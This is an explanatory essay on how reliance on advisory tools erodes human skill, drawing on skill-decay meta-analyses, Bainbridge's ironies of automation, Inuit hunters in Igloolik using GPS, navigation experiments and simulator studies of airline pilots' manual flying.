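# Loss of skill among people who rely on AI advice for their livelihoods

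## What it means to lose a skill to an advisor, and how the loss is measured

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person or group already had, after a tool or another party has taken over the task. The worry is at least as old as industrial automation, and it has spread as automated systems moved from running machines to giving advice, such as which spot on a scan to re-examine or when to sow. People who follow such advice often do better work than they did alone, but this doesn't show whether they can still tell good advice from bad or do the job without advice. Farmers, pilots and health workers need both abilities because they have to keep working when the system fails.

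*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey figures measure worry, and actual loss of skill is hard to measure. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) described a field with few data and reports that often seem to contradict each other. Part of the confusion comes from using one word for several different losses.

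### The terms

Skill decay is the simplest of them. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, define it as the loss of trained or acquired skills after a period of nonuse. It can happen without any machine, as when someone who took a first-aid course three years ago now hesitates over the steps.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone stopped practicing because something else was doing the task. Most people who once knew a dozen telephone numbers by heart now know one or two. Lenharo describes a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system (without AI) for more than a decade. When their employer withdrew it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

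Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the task during the learning years. A child who gets a calculator before learning to multiply may never learn. Mis-skilling means learning a wrong practice from a tool's errors, as when a home cook picks up an unsafe cooking temperature from an app and keeps using it after deleting the app. *AI In Dental Education* places never-skilling in the formative years of training and deskilling among experienced clinicians, while *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career. Mis-skilling is also the hardest of these losses for the person affected to notice because, as Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) put it in *AI as Teammate*, the flawed competency looks like genuine learning.

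Automation bias, unlike loss of skill, is a tendency to follow a system's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. A driver who follows the satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign shows the first, and a writer who overlooks a misspelt name because the spellchecker did not flag it shows the second. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that clinicians who see a system as infallible may fail to question its wrong readings. A fully skilled clinician can do this, so a mistake made while using the tool does not prove that the skill is gone.

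### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have studied the forgetting of skills since the early twentieth century, mostly with no automation in sight. Their usual design is simple. They train people, test them, let them go without practice for a while, and test them again. To pool such studies, researchers express the change in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{later}} - M_{\text{after training}}}{SD}$$

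A negative $d$ means that people got worse. Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 such results and found a large average loss, about −0.95. Their main conclusion is that loss grows from almost nothing on the day of training to −1.4 after more than a year. However, their averages do not show a steady increase. The average was −1.01 for gaps of one to seven days, −1.52 in the second week, −0.65 for gaps of one to three months, and −1.39 for three to six months. Beyond a year, the average was about −1.3, based on only three data points.

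The paper also wrongly describes its figure for more than a year, a $d$ of −1.4, as performance at less than 92% of the earlier level. If scores follow a bell curve, this figure means that about 92% of the scores people had achieved straight after training were higher than the average person's later score. How much worse the work was depends on how widely the scores were spread.

Skill faded more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and accuracy faded about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32). The second result should worry anyone who supervises skilled work, because a person who works as fast as before but less accurately can still look competent.

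A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports and reached the same conclusion about accuracy. People who didn't use a skill lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mix of the two. But the analysis covers only skills with a motor component, such as resuscitation or surgical technique. The judgement that an advisory system replaces is mostly cognitive, so the best data on rates of loss come from a related but different kind of skill.

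*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, found that people retained accuracy better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and that even occasional chances to perform slowed the loss of accuracy. In 378 of its 1,352 results, people improved after a period without practice. The true decay may be larger than the averages, because many of those periods were very short and people partly relearn a task during testing. Nearly half of the gaps in the main analysis were a week or less. Tatel considers it still largely unresolved which tasks fade fastest, apart from laboratory tasks and simple ones.

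Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss (−0.38 across 111 results) and no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of the gap.

Unused skills fade, but how quickly is very uncertain. Applying these rates to working professionals requires extra assumptions. Most people in these studies had learned a task recently, whereas a pilot or a surgeon has years of practice, which probably slows the loss. People who work with an advisory tool also rarely stop practising altogether, because they still do parts of the job themselves.

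### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined which parts of a job people still do after it is automated. She wrote about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the cockpit. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the human operator with two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

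Lost practice becomes a problem when an operator has to take over manual control. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around its target. This skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may have become a beginner again. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong and the standard responses may not work.

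Knowledge also depends on use. People quickly recall what they use often, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly lacks this knowledge and must act on very little information.

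Monitoring the computer is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. More fundamentally, the designers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and they then ask the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

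The argument also applies across generations. The first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators who still have their old skills, but their successors never learned them. A workplace can therefore look safe for twenty years while relying on skills that nobody is replacing. Its problem will then be never-skilling, in which workers never acquire the skill, even if no individual has forgotten anything. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may require the most spending on human training.

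Bainbridge argued from examples and measured nothing herself, but her argument has aged well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. A plant controller acts by itself, whereas an advisor leaves the final decision to its user. But Bainbridge also considered advice, and thought that people who follow it react more slowly and get no practice in working out what to do. How much practice they lose must depend on the tool. A system that asks for the user's own judgement before showing its answer leaves the user more of the work than one that shows its answer first.

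### Four quantities

Studies of reliance measure at least four things, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from treating one as a stand-in for another.

Assisted performance is what the person and the tool achieve together, and unassisted performance is how well the person does without the tool. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the assisted output as $Y$ and the unassisted capability before and after a period of use as $K_0$ and $K_1$. The change in unassisted capability, $\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$, is what matters for skill. Companies that run AI assistants have records of millions of conversations, which show $Y$ but don't measure $\Delta K$.

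People's performance with AI help is not a safe guide to how well they will perform without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. For those who asked, predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they did once the help was gone.

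Detecting a wrong recommendation is another separate skill. A farmer who could not work out a fertiliser dose from scratch may still see that ten times last year's amount is absurd, while a specialist who could do the whole task alone may accept a bad recommendation because the last two hundred were fine. Tsim and colleagues cite experiments in which people caught fewer AI errors as they relied on the AI more, but remained just as confident. If this holds generally, asking people whether they could spot a mistake is close to useless, and researchers have to plant mistakes and count how many are caught. Trattner (2026) concludes in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that this ability cannot be tested with an assistant that is always right.

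The last ability is recovery, which means working out what went wrong, limiting the damage and getting back to an acceptable standard. It depends partly on the fallback, meaning the skills, equipment and people that let work continue when the tool fails, and partly on how quickly a rusty skill returns. Tatel notes that the earliest retention studies found relearning much faster than first learning, so somebody who performs badly at first without the tool may be fine within days. That is soon enough for a cyclist but not for someone giving resuscitation, because the first minute may decide whether the patient lives.

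### Taking the tool away

The obvious way to look for lost skill is a withdrawal test, in which researchers remove the tool and compare people's unassisted performance with their own earlier performance or with that of people who never had the tool. The test is easy to get wrong, most often by mistaking the drop in performance when the tool is removed for the loss of skill.

Trattner, whose subject is the checking of factual claims, separates the two with a pair of definitions. In simplified form, tool-removal cost is

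$$\text{TRC} = E[Y_{\text{tool on}} - Y_{\text{tool off}}]$$

for people with the same history of practice. It shows how much the tool contributes now. A good tool produces a large figure even if its users have lost nothing. The epistemic transfer effect is

$$\text{ETE} = E[Y_{\text{practised with AI}} - Y_{\text{practised another way}}]$$

where both groups work without AI, on new cases, after a delay (Trattner suggests one to two weeks as an example, and longer for professional use).

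In an example with invented numbers, Trattner supposes that people who practised with AI and people who practised without it both later score 70% on their own, while people who did not practise score 60%. In the same example, the AI group's scores drop 20 points as soon as the tool is taken away. A headline could report that drop as a collapse, even though the AI group learned as much as those who practised unaided, and 10 points more than those who did not practise.

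Even a negative transfer effect shows only that people ended up less skilled than they would have with the other kind of practice. To show that they lost skill they once had, a study needs a comparable measurement from before they started using the tool.

Comparable cases are hard to find outside a laboratory. No one meets the same case twice, so a fall in the score may reflect harder cases rather than lost skill. Critics raised this objection to the best-known field result, a fall in polyp detection among colonoscopy doctors after AI was introduced. Their reason, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts, was that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. An experimenter can rotate matched sets of cases between the early and late tests, but a hospital or a farm usually cannot.

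Self-selection is hard to remove. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the people who asked the AI for help did worse afterwards, but people who were struggling may also have been the most likely to ask. Wu and colleagues randomly varied the cost of asking and confirmed that people asked more often when the cost was lower, but this does not make the people who asked comparable with those who did not. Fan finds the same weakness in a group of trials that randomly assigned access to AI and then let participants choose how to use it.

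A lower score can also reflect less effort rather than less skill. In the experiment behind *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people had AI help with the first 12 problems and then lost it. They solved fewer of the remaining problems than a control group and skipped more, about one in five. A skipped problem lowers the score as much as a failed one, though the person might have solved it by trying. Someone whose income depends on the answer would presumably try harder than a volunteer, so a result like this could overstate the loss of ability. It could also be a fair warning, because a worker who has stopped trying is not much more useful than one who has lost the skill. The final sample held 185 people with AI and only 120 without, which suggests that more of the control group had dropped out. If the weaker ones left, those who stayed would have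 made the AI group look worse than it was.

Because measuring the loss can go wrong in so many ways, Fan seems right that no existing study of AI supports a claim about whole populations in either direction.

### What is different about a livelihood

Most of this research uses tasks that people can repeat many times in an hour. A smallholder with one rainy season a year sows only once in that time, perhaps forty times in a working life. If accuracy in sowing faded at the rate reported in the 2025 meta-analysis, more than half of what a new farmer had learned would be gone by the next sowing. That rate surely does not apply exactly, since farmers talk and think about sowing all year. Pilots fly far more often than farmers sow, but they also rarely face the emergencies that call for unaided skill.

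Feedback is also slow. Months pass between sowing and harvest, and rain, pests and seed quality all affect the yield, so a farmer may never find out whether the advice was good. Arthur and colleagues link skill loss to missing or inadequate feedback as well as to rare practice. Farmers make up for limited feedback by combining environmental learning (from their own trials and observations) with social learning (copying or listening to other people). Social learning becomes less useful when the neighbours all use the same advisor, because an error in its advice can reach many of them at once, leaving fewer independent results to compare.

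A volunteer in an experiment loses little by failing a logic puzzle, but a farming household without savings may not get through a failed season. Skills come back quickly, but that is little help when the first attempt determines the whole year's crop. These stakes also make it sensible to rely on the advice. If it is better on average than the farmer's own judgement, every season spent practising without it costs money, and the households with the most to lose from a failed advisor are the least able to afford that.

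People who rely on AI advice for their livelihoods are the hardest to test. A researcher can plant a wrong answer in a puzzle to see who catches it, but it would be wrong to give a smallholder a false sowing date. Evidence about whether farmers notice bad advice therefore has to come largely from unplanned mistakes.

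## Inuit hunters in Igloolik and satellite navigation

Igloolik is a settlement on a small island in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, where people still hunt caribou and walrus for food. In the 1990s, its hunters began carrying Global Positioning System (GPS) receivers, which calculate a position from satellite signals. In *Satellite Culture* (2005), Aporta and Higgs asked how the receivers were affecting a way of navigating that takes years to learn. The article developed from Aporta's thesis, *Old Routes, New Trails* (2003), which is based on interviews in the settlement and hunting trips with local people.

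A GPS receiver, though not AI, gives travellers a position and a bearing that are nearly always correct, and they decide whether to follow the bearing. The case is therefore a good guide to what happens when people stop practising a skill and to the danger of accurate but incomplete advice, but not to the effects of wrong advice.

### Finding the way without instruments

The land around Igloolik is low, and ice covers the sea for much of the year. Older hunters rarely use maps, and a magnetic compass works badly so close to the magnetic pole. They orient themselves by the winds instead. Four winds give the main directions (Uangnaq, for example, blows from the west-northwest), and the full system has 16 bearings. A wind can shift without anyone noticing, so hunters check their direction against the snow. The prevailing wind, Uangnaq, builds drifts called *uqalurait* that point west-northwest.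 A hunter who knows where his destination lies can hold his course by crossing these drifts at a constant angle.

Hunters also use the stars, the sun's path, the tides and currents, and the directions birds fly and sea mammals swim. They know the established routes by their place names. Snow wipes out the trails, and each winter travellers break them again along courses that people have remembered for generations.

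Aporta saw how precise traditional navigation can be on a caribou hunt in February 2001, when the leader had to abandon a sled in one of the flattest parts of the Melville Peninsula. Two days later, the leader guided the party back towards it using the snowdrifts and the position and apparent size of the only visible hill. He then asked Aporta, who had saved the sled's location on a GPS receiver, to take over. The sled was 0.9 km away. Without the receiver, the leader would have driven in circles until he found it.

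Boys learned these skills outside the classroom by travelling with experienced relatives, who asked them during tea breaks or after a hunt where particular places were. Dog teams were slow and quiet enough for people to teach on the move, but snowmobiles are too fast and loud for that.

### Why hunters took up the receiver

In 1998 about 40 hunters in Igloolik owned a GPS receiver, and perhaps 20 to 30 were using one or learning to. Some had got theirs free with an all-terrain vehicle. The early models required users to understand geographic coordinates, which most hunters found too abstract, and some owners never used theirs to navigate. The US government stopped deliberately adding errors to the GPS signal in May 2000, and the local Hunters and Trappers Association began to sell a model that was easier to use at retail price. Within a few years most people in town could get a receiver,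 at least through a relative.

The receiver was most useful in fog and on walrus hunts. Walrus rest on floating ice far from shore, out of sight of any landmark, and a boat has to carry enough fuel for the return trip while leaving room for the animal. Without GPS, a crew heads for the coast and then corrects its course to find the camp, which can burn several gallons of expensive gasoline. In thick fog on the sea ice, even experts have no clues to navigate by. Herve Paniaq, one of the most respected elders, said that he would stop and wait for the fog to lift, but that people with GPS could keep going. Another hunter, George Qulaut, had intended never to use a receiver but changed his mind after seeing one work.

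How much hunters relied on GPS depended on what they already knew. Those who had grown up on the land without formal schooling generally did not use it. Knowledgeable hunters used it as a supplement. In one blizzard, an elder named Airut led his party most of the way to a cabin by his own methods and asked for the GPS receiver only when he needed to locate the cabin itself. Younger hunters with less knowledge relied on GPS most.

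### Straight lines and dead batteries

A basic satellite receiver points straight at the destination, regardless of the surface in between. Sea ice has pressure ridges, thin patches and a floe edge, where the ice attached to the land ends and open water or drifting ice begins. Established routes bend to avoid these places.

Louis Alianakuluk, an elder, told Aporta about a search for an overdue traveller between Igloolik and Hall Beach, a neighbouring settlement. Visibility was poor, and the searchers followed a man with a GPS. The GPS showed the correct position of their destination, but following it could have killed them. Alianakuluk realised that the course was too straight and would take them into a field of pressure ridges, and possibly on to the floe edge. He caught up with the leader, took over, and led the party to the same destination by a detour, steering by the snow that the Uangnaq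 wind had shaped.

Qulaut described a similar disagreement on a foggy walrus hunt. His brother-in-law's receiver showed exactly where Igloolik was, and his uncle, an elder, agreed about the location. But the uncle insisted on following the coast because he expected floating ice on the direct line. A hunter without his knowledge of the ice has no reason to doubt the receiver's arrow. Fog makes this worse because hunters who would once have waited until they could see can now travel by receiver, even though they still can't see the ice.

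*Changing Hazard Exposure*, a study of two Nunavut communities, lists accidents in the region, including one in December 2003 in which two people died when their snowmobiles went into open water on the way from Igloolik to Hall Beach. The entry does not connect the deaths with GPS, but they happened on the same stretch as Alianakuluk's search.

The other danger is that the receiver stops working. Cold drains the batteries, so hunters carry the unit under several layers of clothing. But in ordinary winter conditions, the screen freezes within seconds when they take it out and soon becomes illegible. The satellite signal can also fail, as it did for American farmers during a solar storm in 2024.

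When a GPS unit fails, a traveller who has been following its arrow has to work out where he is from nothing, perhaps in a blizzard. A hunter who has watched the snowdrifts and the horizon all day would already have a rough idea. The traveller is in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator, who suddenly has to take over without knowing the state of the plant. Calling for help may not solve the problem. Some young travellers who get stuck cannot tell experienced hunters over the radio where they are, because they do not know the place names or wind directions.

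### A skill that one generation did not pass on

In March 2001 Aporta presented his research to the elders' association in Igloolik, and the elders brought up GPS unprompted. They all admired it, but they also worried that it could break, that young people would not acquire their elders' knowledge, and that inexperienced hunters would drive on to thin ice or take bad routes by following a straight course. Qulaut and other experienced hunters of his age, who used GPS themselves, had similar concerns. Many hunters said they could already recognise a GPS user's snowmobile tracks because the tracks were too straight.

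Most of this loss comes from people never learning the skill (never-skilling) rather than learning it and then losing it (deskilling). Aporta tells of a seventeen-year-old whose father sent him to fetch a broken snowmobile, with directions based on place names and winds. The boy searched all afternoon and came back distressed. The next day he went straight to the snowmobile with a map that Aporta had printed from GPS data. Blowing snow had covered the machine, so an expert might have struggled too. But if the boy lacked the skill to follow his father's directions, he had probably never learned it, while his father still had it.

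Whether GPS caused the gap is much less clear. From around 1959, families in the region moved off the land into permanent settlements. Children now spent their days in school, and adults with jobs had to fit their hunting into weekends. People in Igloolik were already worried about inexperienced young hunters in the mid-1990s, when the first receivers were just arriving, so GPS cannot have created much of the gap. Theo Ikummaq, a hunter who occasionally used GPS, said that some people his age relied on it to make up for skills their fathers had never taken them out and taught them.

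GPS could still keep the gap open. It lets a young man who cannot read the snowdrifts travel alone, when he would otherwise have to learn, go with someone who could teach him, or stay at home. Keenan Lindell, who worked on a course teaching Inuit youth to hunt and build igloos, told National Geographic that GPS and other technology let more people go out without ancestral knowledge, and that they cope less well when something goes wrong. The people who could teach them are also growing old. According to Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, many of the residents who knew most about wayfinding were in their seventies or eighties and belonged to the last generation born on the land.

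Aporta's evidence comes from interviews, a meeting and what he saw while travelling. It shows convincingly how hunters could lose their skill and why that would matter. But he didn't test how well hunters navigate when their GPS is taken away, so the evidence doesn't show how much worse the GPS generation navigates unaided, or how much of the difference is due to GPS.

Aporta and Higgs based a broader argument on the philosopher Albert Borgmann's "device paradigm", which holds that modern devices deliver a result while hiding the work behind it, so that people no longer need the skills and relationships the work once required. An elder who is asked for directions describes what the traveller will pass on the way, while a GPS receiver gives directions without that description. They concluded that GPS makes engagement with the land optional, but declined to judge how serious that loss was.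 According to a passage quoted in *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)*, a student's seminar post at McGill University, Borgmann recommended GPS as an "adjunct" to Inuit navigation and not as the main method.

The journal printed the article with comments from other scholars. According to another student post, McGill University's *The Meaning of Life cannot be found by Global Positioning Systems*, the geographers Palmer and Rundstrom objected that their field had been studying how geographic technology and society interact for more than a decade, and that Aporta and Higgs had missed important nuances. The objection is mostly about originality and does not answer the elders' worries.

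The two students also objected. One blamed the lack of programmes that teach traditional navigation, and added that GPS also takes months or years to master. This fits the history of Igloolik rather well. The other thought that the advice to keep GPS in a supporting role rested on abstract values that have little place in a harsh environment. Borgmann's reasons may be abstract, but the elders gave similar advice because they were concerned about thin ice and dead batteries.

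### Recorded trails and changing ice

One way to address what a straight-line GPS route leaves out is to put local knowledge into the device. Aporta used GPS and mapping software to record Inuit place names and trails, and found that people with little experience of the method could do the work. *On the Trails of the Inuit* (Chiu, Culling and colleagues, 2009) describes the Igliniit project, which went further. Starting from work in the community of Clyde River, engineers from the University of Calgary adapted GPS so that hunters in Nunavut could record what they observed as they travelled.

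A recorded trail follows the bends of the old route, so following it should be safer than following an arrow. But the recording doesn't help when the battery dies, and a person can follow a line on a screen for years without learning why it bends. The Igloolik Research Centre tried to address this with GPS courses that also introduced Inuit wayfinding. Aporta reports signs of more interest in both, but no formal evaluation of the courses.

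Knowledge of the ice also goes out of date, whether it is recorded or remembered. In Sanikiluaq, a community in the far south of Nunavut, a hunter named Lucassie told ELOKA's *Sanikiluaq Sea Ice Project* that before 2000 the sea around some nearby islands froze over completely and was safe for hunting seals. The floe edge has since retreated, and in several recent winters the ice was too thin to be safe. National Geographic likewise reported that traditional understanding of the weather no longer works quite as it did.

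Changing ice weakens the case for relying on memory of where and when the ice is safe, but probably not the case for learning to judge the ice in front of the sled. If anything, judging the ice matters more when last year's trail may lead into open water. The changes also make accident figures harder to interpret, because a rise could come from less skilled travellers, more dangerous ice, or both.

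### What experiments and tests have measured

Researchers in cities have tested parts of the mechanism in more controlled conditions. In 2008 Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used paper maps, and the third walked unaided after an experimenter had shown them the way once. At each destination, participants estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the shape of the route. The GPS group did worse at both than the group that had been shown the way, according to Dahmani and Bohbot's summary in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020).

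GPS users also did worse than people with paper maps, according to the British Psychological Society's digest of the study. The researchers suggested that GPS encouraged people to look at the screen instead of their surroundings. They also mentioned that participants were unfamiliar with the technology and that the small screen could not always show both the walker and the destination, so part of the disadvantage may be due to the devices of 2008.

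A related experiment suggests that people learn less about a route when a tool plans it for them. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, people who used a tool that displayed the route simply followed it, and later recognised scenes along the way less well than people whose paper map showed no route.

These experiments measured what people learned about a particular place, not whether they had become worse navigators. That difference may be small for a young hunter, who learns to navigate by learning places over many trips. But to show that the effect carries over to unaided travel, researchers have to test people somewhere new without GPS.

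Dahmani and Bohbot studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from a detailed interview, then tested them all, without GPS, in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

In the first maze, participants saw paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to turn left there chose the wrong path. Participants took this test twice, and the second round also showed whether they had learned from their mistakes in the first. In the other maze, they collected objects from some paths and then had to find the rest. Afterwards, they drew a map and explained how they had done the task.

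About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for a second session. The table gives the main correlations with GPS hours. The follow-up column shows the correlation between hours of use since the first session and the change in each score, after adjusting for starting score and earlier GPS use.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (about 50 people) | Later GPS hours and change in score (13 people) |
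|---|---|---|
| First maze, first round | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| First maze, second round | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Use of a landmark-based strategy | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

*The 95% interval excludes zero.

The correlations in the larger sample are small. A correlation of −0.22 means GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation in scores ($r^2 = 0.22^2 \approx 0.05$). Heavy users also needed no more attempts than light users to learn either maze. The follow-up correlations are larger but much less certain. The interval for the strongest, −0.68, runs from −0.91 to −0.10, a range that includes both nearly perfect and very weak relationships.

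The two columns also differ on the first maze. When the researchers compared people with one another, more GPS hours went with worse scores in the first round but not the second. When they followed people over time, the pattern was reversed. The results for map drawing and the number of landmarks used are more consistent. Across all measures of GPS habits, the study tested 55 correlations, and the intervals for 16 of them excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about three, so some of the associations are probably real, though many of the measures overlap.

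All of these results, including the follow-up's, are correlational, because nobody assigned the drivers to use more or less GPS. One alternative explanation is Ikummaq's, that people who navigate badly use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely because people with more GPS hours did not rate their sense of direction any lower (the correlation was 0.07).

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the same study, people's ratings of their sense of direction were unrelated to their performance in the second maze, and those who rated themselves higher did worse in the second round of the first maze (−0.28). Self-ratings that track ability so poorly can't rule out that bad navigators turned to GPS, because some of them may not have known they were bad.

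The follow-up handles this problem better because it adjusts for how well each person navigated at the start. Some other change in people's lives could still have raised their GPS use and lowered their scores. The negative correlation between GPS use and change in scores also does not prove that heavy users declined, because it would appear if they stayed the same while light users improved. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from 13 people, although they consider a causal effect likely.

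Other studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. Dahmani and Bohbot cite a brain-imaging experiment in which people navigating a filmed street network showed less activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for spatial memory, when they followed turn instructions than when they chose the way themselves. Less activity is expected during an easier task and doesn't show lasting harm. *Multisensory GPS impact on spatial representation* recounts that Ruginski and colleagues found long-term GPS users did worse at mentally rotating objects and imagining a scene from another position, but this is another correlation.

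In 2024, *How is GPS used?*, by Topete, He and colleagues, still found little research on how GPS use relates to people's ability to navigate unaided. An experiment that assigned people to drive for months with or without GPS, then tested both groups without it, would show whether GPS use weakens this ability or weaker navigators choose to use GPS more. It would be far easier to run with commuters in Montreal than with hunters on the sea ice, who may need GPS to get home.

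## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Researchers have tested how airline pilots fly with the automation switched off, though nobody has run a comparable test on Igloolik's hunters by taking away their receivers. A full-motion simulator lets researchers do this without endangering anyone, and pilots are used to having their flying judged.

### What the automation does

Cockpit automation includes several systems. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates which control movements will keep the aircraft on its path and displays them as bars on the pilot's main screen. The flight management computer stores the route, which the pilots enter before departure as a list of waypoints, courses, altitudes and speeds. It tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg automatically. A separate alerting system monitors for failures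 and often suggests a remedy.

Pilots program their automated systems, check them and take over when they fail, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. For instance, when the computer works out where to begin the descent, the crew should make their own rough calculation. Many airlines let pilots switch off some of the automation now and then for practice.

None of this automation is AI, and most of it acts instead of advising. The flight director is the closest thing in the cockpit to an AI advisor, because a pilot flying by hand with its bars on the screen still moves the controls but only has to follow the bars.

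### Hand-flying and recent practice

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. Each flew a simulated approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They flew on "raw data", the basic instruments that show how far the aircraft is from the radio beams leading to the runway. At the height where they had to decide whether to land, they still could not see the runway and had to climb away.

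An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as good and the other 22% as tolerable but weaker. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and put 15 in the same category as the first examiner had. All the pilots had just passed their annual licence check, so the test probably missed the weakest flying.

Recent practice predicted to some extent how well the pilots flew, but total flying hours did not. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month (the average was three) held their speed more steadily. The correlation between the number of approaches and the variation in speed was −0.44, which accounts for about 19% of the differences between pilots on this measure. Ebbatson concluded that recent hand-flying matters more than hand-flying earlier in a career.

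The statistical support for that conclusion is mixed. Ebbatson computed 74 measures of each flight and linked 12 of them to recent practice, but only six to career hours on less automated aircraft. However, the reported probabilities imply a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter, two-sided test for career hours. With the two-sided test for both, recent practice is linked to five measures and career hours to six, and chance alone would produce about four for each. The link between recent practice and speed remains significant under the stricter test. It matters more than most of the others because it concerns how accurately the aircraft flew, while career hours were linked only to how pilots moved the controls. But pilots who are good at hand-flying may choose to do more of it, which could also explain the link.

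Work schedules provide a better comparison, because a pilot on long-haul routes lands less often whether or not he likes hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline hand-fly a raw-data approach in a simulator. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
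|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers but landed about seven times as often, which helps to separate the effect of practice from the effects of age and experience. Long-haul pilots were less accurate, and whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the best predictor of accuracy. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or time since flight school.

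An earlier paper, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably including many of the same people as the later study. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed further from the ideal path than a licence test allows. All of them had four simulator sessions a year.

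The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Some of the gap may also reflect flying style, since Haslbeck and Hoermann's later analysis with Gontar found that long-haul pilots more often flew a smooth path and left a small error uncorrected. Both groups had autopilots, but the long-haul pilots landed less often, partly because long flights leave fewer landings to share among pilots. The study therefore shows that pilots with less practice fly less accurately, but not how much of the lost practice is due to automation.

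Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the US standard for an airline transport licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, those pilots had overrated their own skills. If this is common, pilots can't be relied on to notice when they need practice, though 77% of Ebbatson's sample thought automation had made their skills worse.

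### Losing track of the flight

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, investigated whether automation affects the thinking that flying requires as well as the ability to fly accurately. They cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their ability to scan the instruments and work the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of where the aircraft was deteriorated badly.

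Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. With the autopilot off, the pilots mostly kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude, even though only two ever practised with the flight director off as well. But in one hand-flown version of the climb away from the runway, pilots missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases.

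Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to find their way with radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in training and none still practised it. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use it. The trouble was in keeping track of what came next:

- Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart.
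- Seven missed or misjudged the point where they had to abandon the approach.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude, which in cloud can mean hitting the ground.
- Six did not fly the published heading afterwards.

Only one pilot finished without an error.

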